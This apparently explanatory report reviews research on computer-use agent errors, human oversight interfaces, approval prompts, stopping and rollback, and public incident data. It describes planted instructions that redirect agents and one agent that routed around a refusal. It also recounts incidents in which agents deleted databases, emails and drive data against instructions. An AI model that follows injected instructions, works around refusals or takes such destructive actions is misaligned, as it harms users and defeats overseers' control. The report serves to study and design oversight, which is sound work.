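PACT lengthened training by about 2% and doesn't slow the agent when it runs. It needs a reference action for every training step and counts a planned click only if the plan gives the coordinates, so it leaves many execution gaps unrepaired. The results also come from a small model, and larger models may have fewer execution gaps to repair. Ying and colleagues list seven AndroidWorld entries, mostly from proprietary models, that scored between 97.4% and 100%, and the best desktop agents also far outperform this model.

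### When the plan serves the wrong goal

Checks after a click miss goal errors, and so does comparing the action with the plan. If the agent decides to delete April's invoice because of a note on the page, April's row disappears as expected and the check passes. If the first click misses, the agent follows the recovery rule and tries again with better aim. The history-aware critic might catch the deletion, but only because it also compares each action with the user's request, as DeAction does.

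PACT never rewards an agent for carrying out a wrong plan, since it repairs only actions whose plans match the reference. But an agent that has learned to turn good plans into accurate clicks may well do the same with bad ones. If an attacker's instructions take ten clicks and any miss would spoil the attempt, an agent that gets each click right 90% of the time will succeed in about 35% of attempts, rising to about 90% of attempts at 99% accuracy.

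## Plan review, approval and stopping by people

A person who knows what the user wanted could catch a harmful plan that automatic checks let through. How often people do so depends heavily on what the interface shows them and when.

### Who notices an error

In 1984 the psychologist David Woods analysed 99 simulated emergencies handled by 23 experienced nuclear power plant crews. As James Reason recounts in *Human Error*, the crews caught half of their own errors of execution but none of their wrong diagnoses, which were noticed only by someone new to the situation. The crews tended to keep their first diagnosis even as contrary evidence built up.

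In research on everyday errors published in the 1990s, Abigail Sellen found that people catch a slip when the action feels wrong, when the result surprises them, or when something blocks them, as when a key doesn't fit the lock. The first two cues work only if the person has the right intention to compare with the action. Someone with a wrong intention sees roughly what they expected, so another person often notices the error first.

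Agents show a similar pattern. In Bu and colleagues' replays, agents recovered far more often from choosing the wrong interface element than from misunderstanding the objective. That suggests software could catch the slips, while a person new to the run looks for misunderstood objectives. But someone who walks into a control room can read the instruments directly, while an agent's overseer often starts from the agent's own account of the run. If that account contains the wrong diagnosis, the overseer may adopt it.

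### Judging a finished run

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent whose interface shows its plan, actions and screenshots. In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

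Another participant, who was ordering food, believed the log when it listed three items in the basket, but the basket held two. A careful reader could have spotted the guessed price in the log, but would have had to look at the screen to discover the missing item.

The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished runs. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Still, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent went to the right website without showing that it misread the price there.

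For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the list. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants judged finished runs, half of them wrong, with either this interface or the ordinary one:

| Measure | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
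| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The accuracy gain amounts to two judgments out of 48. The published figures imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. The marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick.

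The list is best at exposing assumptions, such as the agent's belief that the family lived outside Washington state and would pay the non-resident price, so it is useful for catching planning mistakes and misread requests. It offers less protection against a perceptual slip that the agent never noticed, because the agent will report the step as successful.

### Checks that miss the error

People can also check a lot without checking the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a supplied test in two, and passed the test but contained a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the test covered only basic functions.

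Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In one defect, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants made some extra check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but the checks addressed a task-specific risk in only 40 of those tasks and produced evidence of the defect in 35. In five of those 35, the participant had the evidence on screen but didn't recognise what it meant. So how often an overseer opens the log or runs a test is a poor measure of oversight.

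A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so this is weak evidence of how quickly the caution fades.

The supplied test exposed errors with a visible symptom, but the reviewer had to find the silent ones. The silent errors most resemble planning mistakes, because the code ran as written but did the wrong thing. A computer-use agent would make a similar mistake if it filled in every field of a form neatly but assumed the wrong tax year.

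### Watching the agent and approving its actions

Reviewing a run after it finishes is too late if the agent has already sent money. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people who watched an agent use websites with dark patterns in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. Dark patterns are designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on eight others. In the oversight tasks, they watched a recording, which they could let run to signal approval or skip to signal disagreement.

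Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the avoidance rates they list rose in ten tasks, stayed the same in four and fell in two. Some rises were large, such as the one for harmful default settings, which participants avoided 33% of the time when working alone and 80% when overseeing Operator.

Operator itself may explain some of the avoidance under human oversight. In an earlier test without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The tasks with those five patterns had the lowest avoidance rates under human oversight, between 25% and 82%. It seems that Operator asked at the right moment and people often approved the manipulated option anyway.

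Watching the agent helped participants notice unexpected steps. When Operator skipped the terms and conditions, for instance, some participants ended the run, which protected them even if they hadn't recognised the manipulation. But participants paid less attention to the rest of the page. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." An overseer who never looks at the other products can't tell that the agent misread a label or chose badly.

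Approval prompts interrupt the agent before particular actions, so they should work better than watching. Their weakness is that people stop reading them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

| Reported practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
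| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve requests by default | 20.6% |

People could choose several answers and were describing their own behaviour, so the true rates of neglect may be higher. According to a figure Salerno and colleagues also cite, users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure alone doesn't establish neglect, but it does mean that approving becomes a habit.

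An approval prompt shows the type of action and sometimes its target. If it names the file, the user can catch a slip, such as "April" in the request when they asked for March's invoice, but only 31.8% of respondents said they focus on the named file. An overseer can spot a planning mistake from a prompt only if they can connect the single action to the plan behind it. A request unrelated to the task is the main sign of a goal error, and 67.3% of respondents said they were less likely to grant such a request.

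### Repairing a run through its plan

Some interfaces let people edit the agent's plan. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the plan on screen as a list. The user can rewrite a pending step, type an instruction such as which of two menus to use, or draw on the screenshot to mark the right target. The system then proposes changes to the remaining steps and leaves the finished ones unchanged.

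Researchers ran 38 difficult OSWorld tasks without human help, and 26 ended in failure or partial success. The paper's first author then repeated those 26 runs and intervened when something went wrong. Twenty-three of the runs improved, 17 of them to full success, with an average of 2.04 interventions per task. Each intervention took less than half a minute.

These are results for an expert who had helped build the system, and the researchers present them as an upper bound. The study also had no control group of unassisted second attempts. If unchanged restarts worked as often as they did for Canale and Soulis (27.7%), about seven of these 26 runs would have succeeded without help, though the agents and tasks were different.

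The breakdown by error type is more useful than the total. Seven runs involved perception errors, and in five runs the agent had the right intention but clicked the wrong element. A short instruction or a mark on the screenshot fixed most of these. In an earlier trial of the system, all six users found drawing on the screenshot more precise than words for correcting a location.

Planning errors were harder to repair once the agent had started. In four runs, a planning error led the agent off course over many steps, and two of these were among the three runs that nobody could rescue. Venkatesan and colleagues conclude that some failures need intervention during planning. The visible plan exposed planning mistakes, but it helped most if someone corrected them before later steps depended on them.

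### Choosing what the overseer sees

A long run contains too many decisions for a person to review them all. One response is to have another model select the few that need attention. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested models in this role with AgentMonBench, a benchmark drawn from software engineering. It has three sets of 100 cases:

- **Unstated requirements.** The program follows a rule that the task description omits, such as how to score unanswered questions. These cases resemble misread requests, since the agent has to fill a gap with its own guess.
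- **Silent changes.** The program departs from its documentation but still passes its tests.
- **Decisions that users later disputed.** The model sees a real session up to the point where the user objected, and has to predict which decision needed the user's confirmation.

The third set is closest to live oversight. The best models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of its cases, using a method that sorts the record into requests, actions and responses. On the raw record, the rate averaged over three models fell from 67% for the shortest sessions to 42% for the longest. Every case in this set contained a disputed decision, so these rates don't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm in an ordinary session.

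None of the three sets isolates injected instructions or aims acquired in training. The benchmark therefore supports using models only to find planning mistakes and doubtful interpretations of a request. A person who reviews only the decisions a model selects will miss any problems in the rest, so the full record should remain available.

### Matching the review to the error

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers and found four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it live, and reviewing the work afterwards. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that errors of perception, decision and execution respond to different controls, and that a failure may appear at a different stage from where it began.

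This and the user studies suggest the following pairings. They are inferences, because none of these studies compared the same interfaces across known error types.

| Suspected error | What a person can do | What the interface should show |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual slip | Confirm the target before a step with serious effects | The marked target on the current screen, with its row or file name |
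| Lapse | Restore the missing instruction | The user's original limits beside the remaining steps |
| Planning mistake | Correct the plan before the agent starts | Assumptions, missing information and the expected effect of each step |
| Misread request | Answer a question or reword the request | The agent's reading of the request and any plausible alternative |
| Injected instruction or aim acquired in training | Stop the run and withdraw access | Effects outside the task, and the permissions still active |

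Checking individual steps is a good way to catch perceptual slips, but a person can't check every one. At five seconds each, approving 318 actions would take about 26 minutes, and most of the approvals would be routine. Software can compare ordinary clicks with the plan and leave the person to confirm steps such as deletions and payments.

Reviewers can catch planning mistakes more easily when the plan states the expected effect of each step. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that clicking the bin icon hides a row. A reviewer who knows what the icon does can spot the mistake in "Click the bin to hide April's row", but not in "Tidy the list, then archive March", which doesn't mention the bin.

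Plan review can also reveal a goal error, but only if the agent writes down what it actually intends to do. Limits on the agent's authority don't depend on its honesty or the overseer's diagnosis. If the agent's account can archive invoices but not delete them, a missed click, a false belief about the bin or an attacker's note can't cause it to delete April's invoice.

Permission limits can still let an agent do more than it was asked to do. One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. The limits also have to refuse actions without asking each time. The same paper describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action did, in part because people set most of the rules to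 "ask" and then approved the overreach when asked.

Refusing one action may not be enough either. Another practitioner refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusal. If the overseer objects to the goal itself, the refusal has to cover every route to it. The surest way to do this is to withdraw access by ending the agent's session and revoking its passwords or tokens from outside. A typed instruction to stop has to reach the agent and take effect, and in some incidents it has failed.

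### Retrying or stopping when the cause is unknown

An overseer often has to act before anyone knows what type of error an agent has made. In an invented example, an agent has just deleted the wrong invoice. It may have misclicked or be following a planted note. The overseer can either let it try again or stop it, withdraw its access and have a colleague finish the job by hand at a cost of $21.

Let p be the chance that the deletion was a goal error, and H the cost of the harm that the next action could do. Suppose a retry costs $1 in time. If the agent has the wrong goal, the retry causes the harm half the time. If it only slipped, it repeats the slip and causes the same harm once in 1,000 tries. Then

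expected cost of retrying = 1 + [0.5p + 0.001(1 − p)] × H

In a hypothetical example, wrongly deleted invoices cost $100 to put right in an accounting program that keeps them in a recycle bin, and $10,000 in one that deletes them permanently.

| Chance of a goal error | Retry, reversible harm | Retry, irreversible harm | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.15 | $15.99 | $21 |
| 1% | $1.60 | $60.90 | $21 |
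| 5% | $3.60 | $260.50 | $21 |
| 30% | $16.07 | $1,508 | $21 |
| 50% | $26.05 | $2,506 | $21 |

In the program with a recycle bin, stopping has a lower expected loss than retrying only if the chance of a goal error exceeds about 40%. In the program that deletes permanently, the threshold is about 0.2%. An overseer who can't decide whether the chance is 1% or 30% doesn't need to settle it before acting, because anywhere in that range it is better to retry in the program with the recycle bin and stop in the other.

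The risk of irreversible harm can justify stopping an agent even when a goal error is impossible. If the agent repeated its slip once in 100 tries instead of once in 1,000, a retry in the second program would have an expected cost of $101 even if p were zero.

Asking a person to approve the retry is an option between retrying unchecked and stopping, and its value depends on how well people judge. Suppose the approval costs another $1 and the reviewer misses harmful actions as often as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants missed wrong answers, 11 times in 24. At a 5% chance of a goal error, a retry with approval in the second program would cost about $121 on average. That is less than half the cost of an unchecked retry but almost six times the cost of stopping.

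The example assumes that stopping works and leaves nothing half done. If the agent has taken a payment out of one account but not yet entered it in another, stopping it may leave an error that costs $500 to fix. The threshold for permanent deletion then rises from 0.2% to about 10%. An overseer with doubts should therefore stop the agent before it starts a set of linked steps.

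## Undoing an agent's actions

Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done. If it has deleted April's invoice and emailed the supplier, someone still has to recover the invoice and correct the email. The agent's context (the text its model receives at each step) may also still contain the misreading, bad plan or planted note that led to the deletion. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats undoing outside effects and rolling back the context as separate problems. A harness can always roll back the context by cutting off its later part, but how much it can undo in the outside world depends on what the agent did.

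*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Rollback was the rarest capability, and rollback of external effects was the rarest kind.

### Three classes of action

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into three classes. An action is reversible if ordinary clicks and keystrokes can undo its effect completely, as when the agent ticks a box on an unsubmitted form. It is compensatable if its effect persists but another action can offset it, such as a cancellation message sent after a wrong notification. It is irreversible if nothing can restore what it changed, as when the agent deletes an account's archives or completes a financial settlement.

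Compensating for an action usually leaves some of its effects in place, since people may have read the wrong message and acted on it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) therefore distinguishes actions that a later step can fully offset from those it can offset only in part.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A recycle bin therefore doesn't always make a deletion reversible. The agent's account may lack permission to restore a deleted invoice, or an accountant may already have filed a return without it.

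The same action can also belong to different classes on different machines. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's reopen command. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in their Chromium and Firefox tests but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor, which allows formatting, disappeared in all three.

This makes it hard to label tools in advance. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools on a five-level scale. They rated 115 of the 203 tools that change anything as irreversible. One of them then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed, and the new rating matched the draft in only 75 of 148 cases. Most of the ratings that differed were more severe than the draft.

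How software treats unknown tools matters more than these disagreements. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats a tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs every action and, after a failure, works backwards through the log, running a compensating action for each entry. If it can't find a compensating action, it assumes the tool has no side effects, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. The assumption fails in the most dangerous case, because an irreversible action has no compensating action.

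### Planning a rollback

Yang, Pu and colleagues built TaskVM, a prototype that plans rollbacks for agents working on a screen. It lists the facts the user wants to change, the facts that must stay the same, and what the applications currently show. When the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM builds a plan from its record of committed actions. It works out the opposite clicks for reversible actions and prepares steps such as sending a cancellation notice for compensatable ones.

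Before undoing anything, TaskVM shows the user a dialog that lists the steps it would restore and marks the effects it can't offset automatically. It also locks and labels irreversible items in the interface. If an agent had ticked a box, announced a meeting and paid a bill, the user would see that TaskVM could untick the box and send a cancellation, but not reverse the payment.

An agent may still be choosing its next click when the user changes the task. TaskVM numbers each version of the task and discards any action that the agent proposed under an earlier one. After each change, a separate model call checks new screenshots, so the agent doesn't check its own work. But the agent and the checker both use GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may misread the same thing.

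TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that tested this. Two ordinary agents, which had no restore function, succeeded in none of their 3 and 5 trials. Across 36 tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21, against 18 and 17 for the ordinary agents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the better ordinary agent. In a separate set of 18 harder tests, its only failure was a rollback that a timing fault blocked.

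In a study of 37 people, 11 used rollback a total of 17 times with TaskVM, while 2 used it a total of 4 times with a chat interface. Participants also rated their control over recovery higher with TaskVM, at 5.56 out of 7 compared with 4.63, but they did not correct more errors. With each interface, 18 of the 35 interventions that the researchers scored ended correctly.

### Protecting later work

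Restoring an old version of a file can erase work people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, sometimes followed by a second edit simulating a colleague's work, and compared three ways of undoing the agent's change. The first restored the whole old file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the versions from before and after the agent's edit with the current one, and tried to remove only the agent's change.

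| Later edit | Put the old file back | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Undoes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

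Each result held for all four test files. A check that compared the file only with its original version would have passed the restorations that erased the colleague's work.

Rolling back one part of a task can also undermine a later part. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that proposes meeting times from an out-of-date calendar and then sends invitations for one of them. If the software redid only the first step, the invitations might name a time that is no longer on the list. The paper's system, also called DART, checks whether finished work has already used the faulty output. If so, it reruns the whole task instead of redoing only the faulty part. A rerun gives a consistent plan, but it doesn't recall the first invitations, so someone still has to cancel them.

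### Restoring the agent with its files

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, roll back the agent's context and its files together. Each time the model is about to make a decision, their software saves a checkpoint

dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ)

where cₜ is the context and sₜ is the state of the working folder. An agent that judges itself stuck picks an earlier checkpoint from a list and writes a note about the failed attempt, such as which approach did not work. The software restores the context and the folder, adds the notes from all abandoned attempts, and lets the agent continue.

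In one task, an agent repaired a library that reads astronomical images, then had to catalogue some files without changing the six that were deliberately corrupt. It ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote those six with valid images. When the agent carried on, it never recovered their exact contents. When it started over after each failure, it got the files back but lost its repairs, and none of its 26 restarts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, it returned to just before the cataloguing, kept the repairs, and used the right setting because its note described the damage.

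Zhuang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, and removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Context, files and notes | 87.8% |
| Context and notes, files left as they were | 43.9% |
| Files and notes, context left as it was | 65.9% |
| Context and files, no notes | 51.2% |

Rewinding the context without the files was worse than never rewinding, presumably because the files no longer matched the agent's context. Leaving out the notes was also worse, since the agent could repeat its mistake. In a separate test on 50 failed runs, AgentRewind rescued 15, while continuing with the same prompt rescued 4. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%.

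After each submission in the main test, the benchmark reported the first requirement that the agent had failed. A screen agent may not get this kind of help. For example, an accounting program won't report that a click deleted the wrong invoice. AgentRewind restores only the files in the working folder, so it can't undo a sent email or recover a record deleted on a company's server.

### Choosing a valid restore point

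The newest checkpoint may already contain the error. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, give the example of a document with an approved version and a later draft that failed a check. If a tool then crashes, restoring the newest checkpoint brings back the failed draft. They argue that software should instead choose a checkpoint based on whether current evidence supports using it.

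The researchers compared the two rules in 4 scripted challenges and 20 that used model-written documents. Restoring the newest checkpoint brought back the rejected version every time, while requiring a passed check brought back the approved one. They had designed the challenges to produce this contrast. Every run under both rules still ended with a correct document, because a later step repaired the rejected version.

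So the tests show that a correct final document can hide a bad choice of restore point, not that a valid restore point leads to better results. The choice should matter more when nobody knows what needs repair. For example, a later check would catch a missing heading but might not cover a planted instruction in the agent's context.

Even a valid checkpoint may not justify an automatic restart. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, and a retry could pay twice. Zhang and Liu's software does not allow a run to continue in such cases, or when the evidence supporting a checkpoint has expired. In 36 test runs, it continued in all 12 where continuing was required and stopped in all 24 where it was forbidden. The runs again used constructed cases with the rules supplied in advance.

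Zhang and Liu also keep a record of attempts outside the state they restore, so that a rollback doesn't erase the history of the agent's actions or reset its retry count. An overseer should likewise copy the action log before any rollback, since an investigator may need it for counterfactual replay.

### How the restore point depends on the error

Suppose a user asks an agent to file a supplier's statement, archive the March invoice and email the supplier afterwards. The agent takes ten steps:

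1. It opens the accounting program.
2. It reads the supplier's page, which includes a notes field that the supplier can edit.
3. It exports the statement.
4. It saves the statement in a shared folder.
5. It writes a plan for the March invoice.
6. It opens the invoice list.
7. It sorts the list by date.
8. It clicks a bin icon, which deletes April's invoice.
9. It marks the job as done in the user's task list.
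10. It emails the supplier to say that the records are in order.

The repairs outside the agent are much the same whichever type of error caused step 8. Someone works backwards, sending the supplier a correction, reopening the job in the task list and restoring April's invoice if the program kept a copy. The type of error does determine how far to roll back the agent's context and how much of its work to trust.

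| Cause of the deletion | Restore the agent to | Before it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: it aimed at March's archive icon and missed | Just before step 8 | Check the target of the next click |
| Lapse: a summary made after step 6 dropped the word "archive" | Just before the summary | Put the instruction back |
| Planning mistake: it planned to click the bin to hide April's row | Before step 5 | Correct its belief about the bin |
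| Goal error: it misread which invoice the user meant | Before step 1 | Withdraw access until the user has reworded the request |
| Goal error: the notes field told it to delete the newest invoice | Before step 2 | Withdraw access, remove the note and have a person decide whether to restart |
| Goal error: a false instruction was in its long-term memory | Before the instruction entered memory, in an earlier session | Withdraw access, clean the memory and have a person decide whether to restart |
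| Goal error: training gave it a tendency to empty lists | No point in the run | Withdraw access and use a different model |

No study has compared restore points across known types of error, so these pairings are inferences, based on the principle that the restored context should no longer contain the cause of the error. If an overseer takes the planning mistake for a slip and goes back only to step 8, the plan to click the bin is still in the context and the agent will probably follow it again. Going back too far does less harm here. An overseer who can't tell a slip from a planted note can restore the agent to before step 2, though this adds a review and six harmless repeated steps.

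Any of these rollbacks also removes the agent's knowledge that it emailed the supplier in step 10. Unless the harness adds that fact to the restored context, the agent may send a second email in addition to the correction. If the step had been a payment, the agent could pay twice.

After a goal error, AgentRewind's notes could carry the attacker's instruction past the restore point. The agent writes the notes at the end of the failed attempt, when the instruction is still in its context, so it could copy the instruction into one. An agent pursuing the wrong goal may also see no reason to rewind. In these cases, a person should choose the checkpoint and write any note.

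Cleaning an agent's long-term memory takes more than deleting one faulty entry, because the agent may have saved other conclusions it drew from that entry. The system in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a memory that someone has already identified as faulty and follows the recorded links to the claims, plans and later memories that relied on it. It keeps whatever has independent support, removes the faulty memory, isolates later memories that repeat its content, and reruns only the steps needed to correct the answer.

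On 150 test cases, this method corrected the failed answer in 85.3%. The best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair, corrected 77.3%. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. A correct answer after a rollback is therefore weak evidence that the wrong aim is gone. The method depends on a complete record of which memory influenced which step, and it can't undo effects outside the agent.

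Rolling back a run doesn't change the model's weights, so any tendency the model acquired in training remains. Restoring the agent to its state before step 1 would leave the same model with the same list to empty.

### What users could not stop or undo

Public incident reports show how often these options are missing after something goes wrong, at least in cases that reach the press. Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 records in two databases for agent products and related terms, which gave 950 candidates. They excluded 255 that involved no agent, no actual harm or no failure in the interaction with people, leaving the 695 incidents in their study. They also checked 280 records that the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 in all.

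The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, and one incident could have several. Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 depending on the type. That is much better than the 0.41 between two models naming the causes of failed runs, probably because most of the 12 types describe what a user could see or do, not why the agent acted. The researchers also coded autonomy as high in 242 incidents and low in 453, counting it as high when the agent took the lead and the user only delegated, approved or observed.

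Four of the types concern stopping or undoing:

| Type of failure | Incidents | With high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The user could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| The failure was visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody could effectively undo or repair the harm | 42 | 20 |

Wang and colleagues warn that these counts cover only publicly reported incidents, so they do not show how common each failure is. Journalists favour severe cases and consumer products, and a company that restores a deleted file has no reason to report the deletion. Most of the high-autonomy cases are also recent, so the difference in the second row may partly reflect newer products.

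Individual cases are more useful for showing which controls were missing. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database after he had told it to make no changes. He found out only afterwards. The agent then described the deletion as unauthorised, but that doesn't show whether it had lost the instruction by the time it acted, still had it and thought the command was harmless, or knowingly disobeyed. These would be a lapse, a planning mistake and a violation respectively, each with a different restore point. An account without permission to delete the database would have prevented the deletion in all three cases.

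Summer Yue could see her OpenClaw agent deleting emails but couldn't stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails. Wang and colleagues describe the deletion as irreversible. The cause is still unknown. If it was a leftover instruction to be proactive, restoring the agent's context without cleaning its files would have left that instruction in place.

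Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's whole drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. The agent was clearing a cache, and may have given the wrong location by a slip or wrongly believed that the command would affect only the cache. A backup on another machine would have helped in either case, provided that the agent couldn't delete it too, as an agent did at PocketOS.

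A cancellation or refund can often compensate for an unwanted purchase, such as the eggs that Operator bought when asked only to find some, but this depends on the shop and how soon the buyer notices. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent able only to report would have returned a list. The cause of the error is unclear from the published account, but removing the agent's ability to pay would have prevented the purchase in any case.

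Sometimes an agent's action harms someone who never used the agent. While exploring a gym's booking system for its user, one agent removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to reverse this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the member's place.

Wang and colleagues note that neither database records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was an approval point, whether anyone could undo the result, or who bore the loss. Adding these fields would show which controls were missing. Finding the cause would require more detail. In the Antigravity case, an investigator would need at least the exact command and whatever the agent wrote before running it.
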